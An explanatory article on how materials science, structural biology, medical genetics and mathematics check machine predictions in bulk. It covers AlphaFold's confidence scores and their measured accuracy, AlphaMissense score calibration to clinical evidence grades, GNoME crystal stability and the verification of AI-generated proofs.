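# How Four Sciences Check Machine Predictions in Bulk: Crystals, Protein Structures, Genetic Variants and Mathematics

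## What the four fields predict and how one prediction is checked

Bulk predictions are computer model outputs that are too numerous for experts to check one at a time. Models now propose crystals in materials science, predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in structural biology and the effects of small gene changes in medical genetics, and produce conjectures, explicit objects and proofs in mathematics. Specialists have ways to test individual outputs of each kind, but most are slow, so people who use these predictions rely on checks that cover a whole collection at once, such as confidence scores, recalculation, large-scale experiments and computer-checked logic. The question is which of those checks justifies which use of a prediction that nobody has examined individually.

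### Crystals

An inorganic crystal is a small block of atoms repeated in three dimensions. To propose one, a model must specify the composition (which elements, in what ratio) and the arrangement, meaning the size and shape of the repeating block and the position of every atom inside it. For example, GNoME, Google DeepMind's neural network for finding new materials, proposed the crystal Mo₅GeB₂. The formula gives five atoms of molybdenum and two of boron for each atom of germanium, and the predicted structure shows where those atoms sit.

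The proposal also includes a claim that the crystal is stable. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, define a stable material as one that does not decompose into similar compositions with lower energy. Materials scientists say such a crystal lies on the convex hull, or "the hull". Stability in this sense is judged against known competitors, so a crystal can stop counting as stable when somebody finds a better one. GNoME's search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier discoveries, but only about 380,000 stayed on the hull once the new structures were also compared with each other. Stability also doesn't determine which materials can exist. Merchant and Cubuk give the example of carbon, which is more stable in graphene-like layers than as diamond, although diamonds still last a long time.

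To check one proposal, a chemist makes the substance, often by heating a mixture of ingredients until they react, and then shines X-rays on it. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

*n*λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where *n* is a whole number. The positions of the reflections therefore depend on the spacings inside the crystal, and their strengths depend on which atoms sit where. The chemist calculates the diffraction pattern that the proposed arrangement would give and compares it with the measured one. A close match is good evidence for the proposal, though similar arrangements can give similar patterns. A failed synthesis is much weaker evidence against it, since the chemist may simply have picked the wrong temperature or the wrong ingredients.

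This process is slow. Merchant and Cubuk write that each new stable crystal can take months of experimental work. At one month per crystal, a single laboratory working on one crystal at a time would need more than 31,000 years to test all 380,000.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into strongly affects what it does in the cell. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each position in the chain. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) publish the predictions in the AlphaFold Database. One entry, Q8I3H7, is for a protein that may protect the malaria parasite from the immune system.

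The structural prediction for Q8I3H7 gives the positions of the protein's atoms. The claim that the protein protects the parasite needs separate evidence. The prediction also applies only to one exact amino-acid sequence. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* report that the sequences of 276,539 proteins changed between versions 4 and 6 of the database, so anyone still using the old file for one of those proteins has a prediction for a slightly different sequence.

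Biologists check a predicted protein structure against one they have worked out by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, they crystallize the purified protein, record how the crystal scatters X-rays and use the results to map where its electrons are. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, take electron-microscope images of many copies lying at different angles and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. In both methods, they then fit the protein's chain of atoms into the map. They can then lay the predicted structure over the fitted one and measure how far apart corresponding atoms are.

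The quality of the map limits the comparison. Parts of a protein that move appear blurred, so the experiment gives no firm position for them to compare with the prediction. A protein may also take one shape alone and another when it binds a partner, so a mismatch sometimes means that the experiment and the prediction show different states of the same molecule.

### Missense variants

A gene encodes each amino acid of a protein with three DNA letters. A missense variant is a DNA change that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The textbook example is sickle cell disease, in which a single-letter change in the gene for beta-globin, a component of haemoglobin, replaces glutamic acid with valine. People who inherit that change from both parents have the disease.

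Most missense variants have no such history. AlphaMissense, also from Google DeepMind, assigns each possible variant a number between 0 and 1, with a higher number meaning that the variant is more likely to cause disease. The score applies to the variant in general and leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know about a particular patient, such as which disease to expect, how severe it will be, at what age it will begin, and whether one inherited copy is enough to cause it.

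Clinical geneticists combine several kinds of evidence to judge whether a variant causes disease, because no instrument can measure this directly. They ask whether the variant is more common in patients than in other people, whether the relatives who carry it are also the ones who are ill, and whether it is too common in the general population to cause a rare disease. Functional evidence comes from the laboratory, where researchers may, for instance, put the variant into cells and measure whether the altered protein still does its job. A protein can work poorly in a dish without making anyone ill, so geneticists must interpret functional results together with the clinical evidence.

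Many variants are so rare that geneticists have seen them in only one or two families, so there is often too little evidence to classify them as harmful or benign. Such a variant is labeled a "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS), and while it keeps that label, there is no accepted answer to check a prediction against. Yet these are the variants for which doctors would most like a prediction.

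### Conjectures, constructions and proofs

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true without having proved it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes one that dates from 1983, when Yurii Nesterov devised a faster way of finding the lowest point of a function. The method moves downhill in steps, and the size of each step depends on the path so far. Nesterov could not prove that the method always settles at the lowest point instead of overshooting it for ever, and for 42 years nobody else could either. Testing it on a million functions would have made the conjecture more believable, but only a proof could establish it, because a single exception would make it false.

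A construction is an explicit object whose claimed properties anyone can check directly. Quanta Magazine mentions arrangements of points on a grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. If a model proposes such an arrangement of 100 points, a computer can check all 161,700 triples almost instantly. But checking triples cannot show that no larger arrangement fits on the grid, because that claim covers every possible arrangement and needs a proof.

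Some constructions are counterexamples, objects that show a conjecture is false. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) sorts the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. It counts 78 counterexamples, and most of the other results are general arguments.

A proof is correct if every step follows from what came before and the last line is the statement to be proved. Usually another mathematician checks this by reading the proof. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on Nesterov's problem with ChatGPT, which kept producing incorrect proofs with useful pieces in them. He checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. A computer can also check a proof if somebody writes it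 in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each logical step.

Mathematics has an advantage over the other three fields because a complete written proof contains what a competent reader needs to judge whether it is right. A crystal structure file, for example, contains nothing that could show whether a furnace will produce the crystal. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* describes two problems a mathematical manuscript can have besides a false step. It may rest on an assumption that is too strong, or it may prove something mathematicians already knew.

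### How large the collections are

| Field | Collection | Size | What one entry contains | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | GNoME | 2.2 million structures, of which 381,000 lie on the updated stability hull | A composition and an atomic arrangement | Merchant and Cubuk, who round the smaller figure to 380,000 |
| Structural biology | AlphaFold Database, version 6 | 241,070,489 structures | Atomic coordinates for one protein sequence | EMBL-EBI |
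| Medical genetics | AlphaMissense | About 71 million possible human missense variants | A score for one amino-acid replacement | Google DeepMind's 2023 release |
| Mathematics | OpenAI's release of October 2026 | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | A written argument for one or more claims | Retraction Watch |

The protein count covers single chains. Proteins often work in pairs or larger groups, called complexes, and the database has begun to include predictions of these too. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, the partners have calculated about 30 million complexes. They added 1.7 million high-confidence predictions, each of two identical proteins bound together, and set aside another 18 million lower-confidence ones for bulk download.

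The mathematical collection is much smaller than the others. It had 722 manuscripts at release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and 719 after the withdrawals. But each paper takes a lot of work to check. Leech and colleagues describe one in the release that runs to 199 pages, and few people are able to referee it. There are more manuscripts than problems because one family of papers can hold a main result together with its consequences or alternative proofs, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains.

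### Ground truth and calibration

Ground truth is the independent measurement, classification or proof used to judge a prediction. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what served as ground truth. Merchant and Cubuk report that GNoME's discovery rate rose from under 10% to over 80% as they improved the model. They counted successes using density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating a crystal's energy, so the 80% is a rate of agreement with another calculation. The share of these crystals that a laboratory could make could be much lower.

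Many models give each prediction a confidence score, which estimates how accurate the prediction is or how likely it is to be right. Calibration means matching these scores to observed accuracy. Suppose a model gives some predictions a score of 0.9, meant as a probability. Researchers collect a few thousand of these predictions whose correct answers they know and count how many are right. If about 90% are, they can read 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, at least for new predictions that resemble the ones they counted.

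### False positives and base rates

The proviso about resemblance matters because a test that performs well on known cases can still give mostly wrong answers on new ones if true cases are rarer among the new ones. The base rate is the share of true cases among all the candidates. A false positive is a false candidate that the test marks as true.

Suppose that a test is right 90% of the time on true cases and 90% of the time on false ones. Apply it to 1,000 candidates of which 10 are true:

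| | Flagged as true | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really true | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Really false | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The test flags 9 true candidates and 99 false ones, so a flagged candidate has about an 8% chance of being true. With a base rate *b*, the general formula for this test is

chance that a flagged candidate is true = 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

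This gives the 8% at *b* = 0.01, and 90% at *b* = 0.5 with the same test. Someone who calibrated the test on an even mixture of true and false cases would expect nine in ten flagged candidates to be true. If they then ran it on candidates of which one in a hundred is true, they would find that about one in twelve of those flagged is true.

A large part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the base rate for most bulk predictions. For example, the Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model, and the manuscripts it released cover 372 of them. The number of sound results among the 372 depends on how many problems the model solved and how well the selection separated correct solutions from plausible failures.

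A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is also as accurate as the first, running it on the 108 flagged candidates leaves about 8 true ones and 10 false ones, so the chance that a remaining candidate is true rises from 8% to 45%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first test, it passes all 108 candidates and the chance stays at 8%. Two tests built from the same data may well share their mistakes.

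### What it means to trust a prediction

In practice, trusting a prediction means using it for a stated purpose without checking it individually. The definition has to include the purpose because the same error rate can be low enough for one purpose and too high for another.

If the 108 flagged candidates were crystals, the list would be useful to a chemist looking for something to make next month. Assuming she can make every true candidate, she would succeed about once in twelve tries with the test, compared with once in a hundred without it, and each wrong entry would mean one failed experiment. If the candidates were genetic variants and the decision were whether to operate on a patient, relying on the list would be indefensible, because 92% of its entries are wrong.

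The 892 candidates that the test did not flag include only one true case, so a researcher who just wants to shorten a list can discard them all and lose only that case. Discarding them would be a bad choice if the missed case were a patient's disease-causing variant.

Mathematicians can tolerate less error than most researchers, at least when they build on a result instead of just taking ideas from it. A later theorem can depend completely on an earlier one, and if the earlier proof is wrong, the later proof fails too, however careful its author was.

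## Confidence scores attached to predicted protein structures

A confidence score is the check that takes the least extra work on a bulk prediction, because the model computes it along with the prediction. Every structure in the AlphaFold Database comes with such scores, and most of the proteins in it have no experimental structure to compare with. The same network produces both the coordinates and the scores, so the scores need independent evidence to support them. A lot of evidence supports them as estimates of local accuracy, but much less supports using them to judge whether two proteins bind, which people also do.

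### Measuring the error in a structure

To learn to predict its own error, a network needs a numerical definition of that error. One option is to overlay the predicted and experimental structures and average the distances between corresponding atoms. This works badly for proteins with several domains, which are parts of the chain that fold more or less independently. If a prediction has two perfect domains at the wrong angle to each other, no overlay fits both, and a whole domain can count as wrong.

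Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, avoided this problem with the local distance difference test, which compares distances inside one structure with the same distances inside the other. AlphaFold 2, the version behind the database, uses a form of the test that involves only the central carbon atom (Cα) of each residue, a residue being one amino acid in the chain. For a given residue, take all the others within 15 ångströms (Å) of it in the experimental structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The residue's score is

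lDDT = 100 × [*p*(0.5) + *p*(1) + *p*(2) + *p*(4)] / 4,

where *p*(*t*) is the share of those neighbours whose distance from the residue is right to within *t* Å. Suppose a residue has four neighbours, and the predicted distances to them are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å:

| Error in the distance | Within 0.5 Å | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Å | yes | yes | yes | yes |
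| 0.8 Å | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5 Å | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 Å | no | no | no | no |
| Share within tolerance | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The average of the four shares is 56.25%, so the residue scores 56 out of 100. The score would be the same if the fourth neighbour's distance were wrong by 50 Å, because an error of 5 Å already exceeds every tolerance.

### How AlphaFold predicts its own score

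During training, AlphaFold predicts structures that are already in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, so the training software can calculate the true lDDT of every residue. A small extra network, the confidence head, learns to predict each residue's lDDT from the main network's internal description of that residue, which *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* gives as a list of 384 numbers. When a protein has no known structure, the true lDDT cannot be calculated, but the confidence head still estimates it.

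The head divides the scale from 0 to 100 into bins and gives a probability for each bin, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The published score, pLDDT, is the average of the bin midpoints weighted by those probabilities. Suppose, with wider bins than the real ones, that the head gives a residue a 70% chance of scoring about 95, a 20% chance of about 85 and a 10% chance of about 45. Its pLDDT is then

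0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.1 × 45 = 88.

Because pLDDT is a single number, a residue that is slightly off and certain to score 88 can get the same value as one that is probably excellent but has some chance of being badly wrong.

### PAE and ipTM

Since pLDDT is a local score, two domains can each have a pLDDT above 90 while their relative position is uncertain. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* recommends using it to judge confidence within a single domain. For the arrangement of domains, AlphaFold gives a second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE). For two residues, *x* and *y*, the PAE is AlphaFold's estimate of how far *x* would lie from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at *y* (Google DeepMind, 2021). The network calculates the PAE for every pair of residues from its internal description of that pair.

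The result is a square table of errors, ranging from 0 to about 30 ångströms. In a protein with two well-predicted domains joined by a flexible linker, the entries are low when *x* and *y* are in the same domain and high when they are in different ones. A biologist who wants to know whether a groove between the two domains is real should check those high entries, regardless of the pLDDT on either side of it.

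AlphaFold can also condense the predicted errors into one number for a whole structure. It does this with the TM-score, an older measure of overall similarity in which a residue with position error *e* contributes

1 / (1 + (*e*/*d*₀)²), with *d*₀ = 1.24 ∛(*L* − 15) − 1.8,

where *L* is the number of residues. For 200 residues, *d*₀ is about 5.3 Å, so an error of 2 Å contributes 0.87 and an error of 15 Å contributes 0.11. To get the predicted TM-score (pTM), the software aligns on one residue, averages the expected contributions of all the residues, repeats this for every possible choice of alignment residue and keeps the highest average.

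The interface version, ipTM, is for complexes of two or more chains. It is calculated the same way but counts only pairs of residues in different chains. A high ipTM is a prediction that the chains are placed correctly relative to each other. The user chooses which chains to submit together, and the score does not measure how strongly they would bind in a test tube.

### How well pLDDT matches real accuracy

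Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains whose structures had come out after the cut-off date for AlphaFold's training data. The line that best fits their results is

true lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so a chain with a pLDDT of 90 has a true score of about 88.6 on average. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, repeated the comparison for 2.8 million individual residues and found almost the same line.

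The scores are well calibrated in the sense of the previous section, but only on average. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76 for chains and 0.73 for residues, which leaves almost half of the variation between residues unexplained. With a thousand residues at a pLDDT of 90, a biologist can be fairly sure of their average accuracy but much less sure of the accuracy of any particular residue. Both tests could cover only residues whose atomic positions had been determined by experiment, because the true lDDT can't be calculated without them.

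Structural biologists usually read the scale in four bands. Above 90 is "very high" confidence. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues chose this cut-off because about 80% of side chains (the parts of amino acids that stick out from the protein's backbone) start off in the right direction above it. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is generally right. Between 50 and 70, confidence is low, and below 50, Google DeepMind advises against reading the coordinates as a structure at all. A score that low may still be informative, because it often marks a disordered region, which has no fixed shape. In a standard benchmark, a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time.

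Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that only 36% of residues in the human proteome, the full set of human proteins, had a pLDDT in the top band, above 90. Including those, 58% had a pLDDT above 70.

### Comparison with experimental maps

An experimental structure is somebody's interpretation of a map, so where it disagrees with a prediction, the prediction could in principle be the better of the two. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* by comparing predictions directly with maps. They took 215 recently deposited crystal structures, chosen because they had probably been hard to solve, and solved each one again with automatic software. For most of the analysis they used the 102 that gave the best maps. They calculated these maps without using the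 deposited structures, but they did start from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias in the maps ought to favour AlphaFold.

The deposited structures fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from gentle distortion, in which each stretch of the protein is about right but the whole is slightly bent or a domain has shifted. When Terwilliger and colleagues warped the predictions to remove this distortion, the correlation rose to 0.67.

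They then measured how far each Cα atom in a prediction lay from its position in the deposited structure. For comparison, they did the same with 926 pairs of high-resolution crystal structures, each pair showing the same protein packed differently in its crystal:

| | Median difference | Share differing by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Predicted, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
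| Predicted, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Predicted, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

A typical residue in the top band is therefore off by less than half the width of a carbon atom, which is still about twice the difference between two experiments. One in ten residues in that band is off by more than 2 Å. This probably overstates how often pLDDT is wrong, because the comparison superimposed whole chains, so a well-predicted domain in the wrong place counts as an error even though its high local score is accurate. But some of the errors are clearly local. In one protein (PDB entry 7s5L), the predicted backbone of six consecutive residues, all with a pLDDT above 90, runs outside the map, while the deposited structure follows the map closely.

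Side chains matter most to drug designers because they line the pockets where drugs bind. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the deposited ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystal structures were 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked the 733 residues that the original publications had discussed by name, presumably because those residues do something important. The predictions for 53 of them (7%) were incompatible with the map, so AlphaFold was no more reliable on these residues than overall.

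These errors are hard to spot by looking at the prediction alone. The predictions scored slightly better than the experimental structures on the usual tests of protein geometry. For example, 0.2% of their side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the experimental structures.

In this sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with only 36% in human proteins, so an average over the sample would overstate AlphaFold's accuracy on human proteins. The rates for each pLDDT band should apply better to human proteins, although the sample has few residues in the two lower bands.

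Whether those rates are good enough depends on the job. Terwilliger and colleagues give the example of a biologist who compares distantly related proteins to work out how they evolved. Such proteins may differ by 2 or 3 Å, so a typical error of 1.1 Å has little effect. The same error could ruin an attempt to fit a drug molecule into a pocket in the protein.

### What the scores leave out

AlphaFold 2 takes an amino-acid sequence as input and cannot be given the small molecules, metal ions or chemical modifications that a protein carries in the cell, but its predictions sometimes reflect them. Jumper and colleagues show a zinc-binding site where AlphaFold placed the side chains accurately around a zinc ion that it does not model. They explain that the network produces the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which here is the one with zinc bound. pLDDT can therefore be high even when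 a user needs the empty form and the prediction shows the bound one.

The same goes for proteins that take more than one shape. In PDB entry 7t26, the prediction does not match the map at two residues where the map is broken, and Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that the chain may take several positions there, possibly including the predicted one. Scores for whole structures have this problem too. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pTM with the true TM-score for 151 long chains, the correlation was 0.84, and the prediction whose pTM most overestimated the TM-score seemed to be a plausible alternative conformation. Some proteins switch between two very different folds. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes the cases where AlphaFold finds the second fold to memorized structures.

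AlphaFold's single-chain predictions are also much less accurate where a chain gets its shape mainly from contact with different chains. In the example that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues show, however, pLDDT was correctly low in the affected region.

Confidence scores are most likely to mislead geneticists when applied to point mutations. A missense variant can make a protein unstable or stop it from binding its partner while barely changing its folded shape. The confidence head is trained to predict how closely a predicted structure matches the experimental one, not the energy that holds the structure together. A high pLDDT for the mutant sequence is therefore poor evidence that the mutant protein works.

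### Regions with low pLDDT

With 42% of human residues at or below 70, it would be useful to know whether everything down there is equally worthless. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, surveyed the human predictions in the AlphaFold Database and found that it isn't. They sorted low-scoring residues by two properties that software can calculate from the coordinates. One is packing, meaning how many contacts a residue makes with other parts of the protein. The other is the number of geometric faults, such as bond angles that real proteins almost never have. Most low-scoring residues fall into three types:

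| Type | Packing | Geometric faults | What the coordinates are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | Close | Few | Sometimes close to the real structure |
| Pseudostructure | Loose | Few | Misleading: looks like badly formed helices and strands |
| Barbed wire | Loose | Many | Nothing, except as a sign of disorder |

Barbed wire consists of wide loops that touch almost nothing. Williams and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold produces it by default where it has made no real prediction. Discarding regions with a pLDDT below 50 removes most of it. Pseudostructure is harder to filter out because it occurs at every score from 20 to 70, so pLDDT alone cannot separate it from the near-predictive regions.

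The evidence that near-predictive regions are accurate is encouraging but thin. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 of those had an experimental structure covering much of the low-scoring part. The best matches were in a large complex that helps cells start making proteins, where two predictions with low and very low scores matched a cryo-electron microscopy structure well. Four of the other matches are weaker evidence because the experimenters had used the predictions to build their models. Many near-predictive regions may fold only when they bind a partner, which would explain both the low scores and the shortage of experimental structures.

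Williams and colleagues have automated the classification, so it can serve as a second bulk check after pLDDT. It can recover some usable regions that a pLDDT cut-off of 70 would discard, but it cannot detect a confident, well-packed prediction with the wrong fold, which they consider the most dangerous kind of error.

### Do the scores predict binding?

Protein designers use computers to propose new proteins that should bind to a chosen target, and they can propose far more than they can make. They commonly rank the candidates by ipTM or a related score and test the top of the list, although nobody trained the score to predict binding.

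*Overconfident*, a post by Harman and Murakowska for the biotechnology company A-Alpha Bio, cites two earlier studies with seemingly conflicting findings about interface scores. One pooled laboratory tests of 3,766 designed binders and found that interface scores were among the best computational predictors of success. The other analysed a contest to design proteins that bind EGFR, a receptor on the surface of cells. In that contest, the interface score ipTM had an AUROC of 0.64, which means that a randomly chosen binder outscored a randomly chosen non-binder 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both findings can be true if the other computational predictors are even less accurate.

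Long disordered tails are known to lower ipTM even when the interface is well predicted. A newer score, ipSAE, reduces this effect by leaving out residue pairs with a large predicted error. Harman and Murakowska tested ipSAE against the company's own measurements of binding strength. They predicted the complexes with Boltz-2, a more recent model than AlphaFold 2, and counted a pair as binding if its measured affinity was stronger than one micromolar.

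ipSAE filtered out many non-binders in a test of about 97,000 pairings of a target with a VHH, a small antibody fragment. But its false positive rate stayed above 10% in every prediction setup tested, and it did not reliably rank the binders by strength. That false positive rate is a serious problem for a designer when few candidates bind. If 5% of the candidates bind and the filter keeps all of them along with 10% of the rest, only about a third of the candidates it keeps will bind.

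For VHHs with point mutations, ipSAE did no better than random selection against natural targets, but enriched for binders about fivefold against newly designed proteins. Harman and Murakowska suggest that the difference may arise because the natural complexes, unlike the designed ones, were in Boltz-2's training data.

These results are not conclusive. Harman and Murakowska ran Boltz-2 without alignments of related sequences, which may have reduced its accuracy, and their conclusion that the field needs large sets of affinity measurements favours a company that produces them. Still, their advice to use interface scores to discard poor designs, but not to pick the strongest binder, also fits the contest result.

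### AlphaFold 3 and later models

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, accepts small molecules, ions, DNA and RNA as well as protein chains. This partly solves the problem of missing ligands, provided that the user knows which ligand to include. The confidence score has changed accordingly. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that AlphaFold 2 gives one pLDDT per residue, based on Cα atoms, while AlphaFold 3 considers all atoms. The error rates that Terwilliger and colleagues measured for each band therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the new scores.

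Low-confidence regions also show signs of change in AlphaFold 3. Williams and colleagues say that it may give higher scores to regions that were near-predictive under AlphaFold 2, which would be an improvement. It may also build folded-looking structure where AlphaFold 2 produced barbed wire, which would remove a useful warning. They lacked the large collection of AlphaFold 3 predictions needed to check either possibility systematically. As of 2025, the AlphaFold Database still served AlphaFold 2 models, so the older calibration applies to most of the structures people download.

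### Predictions as starting models

Structural biologists do use unexamined predictions heavily in one setting, when solving new experimental structures. In X-ray crystallography, calculating a map requires the strength of each scattered X-ray wave and its phase (where its peaks fall relative to those of the other waves), but the detector records only the strength. In a technique called molecular replacement, the crystallographer takes a model that resembles the protein, finds how it fits into the crystal, calculates the phases it would give and combines them with the measured strengths. The resulting map is rough but often good enough to show where the model needs correction.

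The model used to come from a related protein with a known structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold predictions have worked in cases where every model from the PDB had failed. Software usually removes residues with a pLDDT confidence score below 70, may split the rest into domains, and converts pLDDT into an estimate of how blurred each atom should appear, so that doubtful atoms count for less. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool called PredictAndBuild, which then alternates between rebuilding the model to fit the map and rerunning AlphaFold with the rebuilt model as a guide.

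A crystallographer can afford to start from a prediction that nobody has checked because the measured strengths do not depend on it. She can calculate the strengths that any model would produce and compare them with the measured ones:

*R* = Σ |*F*(measured) − *F*(calculated)| / Σ *F*(measured),

where *F* is the amplitude of a scattered wave. A perfect match gives 0. To prevent the software from lowering *R* by overfitting, she sets aside a small part of the data, never uses it to adjust the model, and calculates a "free *R*" from that part alone. Terwilliger and colleagues used this test to select their 102 maps, requiring a free *R* of 0.30 or better. Fewer than half of the 215 structures passed after automatic rebuilding.

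The map can also reveal a single misplaced side chain. In PDB entry 7vgm, AlphaFold placed the side chain of residue 32 about 3.9 Å from its position in the deposited structure. The average map density was 2.8 at the deposited atoms and 0.1 at the predicted ones, on a scale where 0 is the average for the whole map. Terwilliger and colleagues estimated the probability that the prediction was the better fit at less than one in ten billion. The error was visible even though the software had started from the AlphaFold prediction when it made that map.

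This protection is weakest where the map is blurred. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest using predictions as candidate shapes for segments that the map does not show clearly. This is reasonable, since a plausible guess is more useful than a gap for many purposes. But the data in those segments may not be enough to show that a guess is wrong, so the deposited structure can end up repeating AlphaFold's prediction while being labelled experimental.

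## Converting variant-effect scores into graded clinical evidence

On average, biologists can read AlphaFold's pLDDT almost at face value, but they can't read an AlphaMissense score as the probability that a variant causes disease. Researchers who calibrated AlphaMissense for clinical use found that a score of 0.9 provides only the weakest of four grades of evidence, which starts at a probability of about 10%. Their method converts a raw score into a grade that a clinical laboratory can combine with other evidence about the variant.

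### AlphaMissense's score and its cut-offs

More than 400 programs predict variant effects, according to *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025). These programs have no common scale. REVEL, which combines the outputs of older programs, gives scores from 0 to 1. ESM1b, a language model for protein sequences, gives mostly negative scores, with lower scores for variants it predicts to be more harmful. CADD, an older program, gives scores that run into the tens. Each program ranks variants from least to most suspicious, but its scores have no fixed meaning outside that ranking.

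Google DeepMind trained AlphaMissense without clinical classifications. It treated variants found in human populations as if they were harmless and unobserved variants as if they were harmful. A high score therefore means that a variant resembles the unobserved ones, which is only a rough guide to whether it causes disease.

When Google DeepMind released the scores in 2023, it labelled variants above 0.564 "likely pathogenic" (likely to cause disease), those below 0.34 "likely benign", and the rest "ambiguous". It chose the cut-offs so that the first two labels would each be right about 90% of the time on variants from ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories deposit their classifications. These cut-offs put 32% of all possible missense variants in the likely pathogenic group.

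The 90% depends on the share of pathogenic variants in the test. If that share were half, the same label would be right only about 29% of the time on rare variants, an estimated 4.41% of which are pathogenic, as explained below. The 90% is also an average over all variants scoring above the cut-off, so a variant scoring 0.58 gets the same label as one scoring 0.99, even though the first is less likely to be pathogenic.

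Bergquist and colleagues also object to the wording. In clinical genetics, "likely pathogenic" means that a variant has at least a 90% probability of being pathogenic after a geneticist has combined several kinds of evidence, and a single program's output does not meet that standard.

### The clinical rules and their likelihood ratios

In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published rules for classifying variants in genes that cause inherited disease. A geneticist checks the variant against a list of coded criteria. PM2, for example, applies if the variant is absent from a control population, and PM1 if it lies in a functionally important part of the protein. Other criteria cover affected relatives and laboratory assays of the altered protein. Each criterion is evidence that the variant is either pathogenic or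 benign, and is rated supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. The geneticist combines the criteria that the variant meets to place it in one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

Computational predictions have two codes, PP3 for evidence that a variant is pathogenic and BP4 for evidence that it is benign. Under the 2015 rules, both counted only as supporting evidence, and only when several programs agreed. The rules set no score thresholds, so laboratories often used the developers' cut-offs. Agreement between programs was also weaker evidence than it looked, because many of them draw on the same data.

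In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues put numbers on the strengths. They treated each piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the variant is pathogenic than if it is benign. Bayes' theorem then gives

posterior odds = LR × prior odds,

where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The prior odds apply before the geneticist considers the evidence, and the posterior odds apply afterwards. For a variant with several pieces of evidence, the combined ratio is

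LR = *c*^(*V* + *S*/2 + *M*/4 + *P*/8),

where *V*, *S*, *M* and *P* are the numbers of very strong, strong, moderate and supporting pieces. Two supporting pieces are therefore worth one moderate piece, and two moderate pieces are worth one strong piece.

The constant *c* has to be large enough that the combinations in the 2015 rules give a probability of at least 90% for "likely pathogenic" and 99% for "pathogenic". Its value depends on the prior. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed a prior of 10%, based on clinical experience, and obtained *c* = 350. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, estimated a prior of 4.41% from population data and obtained *c* = 1,124. Laner (2026) lists the older ratios along with the points that a later version of the system assigns to each strength:

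| Strength | Points | LR with a 10% prior | LR with a 4.41% prior | Chance of being pathogenic after this evidence alone (4.41% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 10.0% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.79 | 21.1% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 60.7% |
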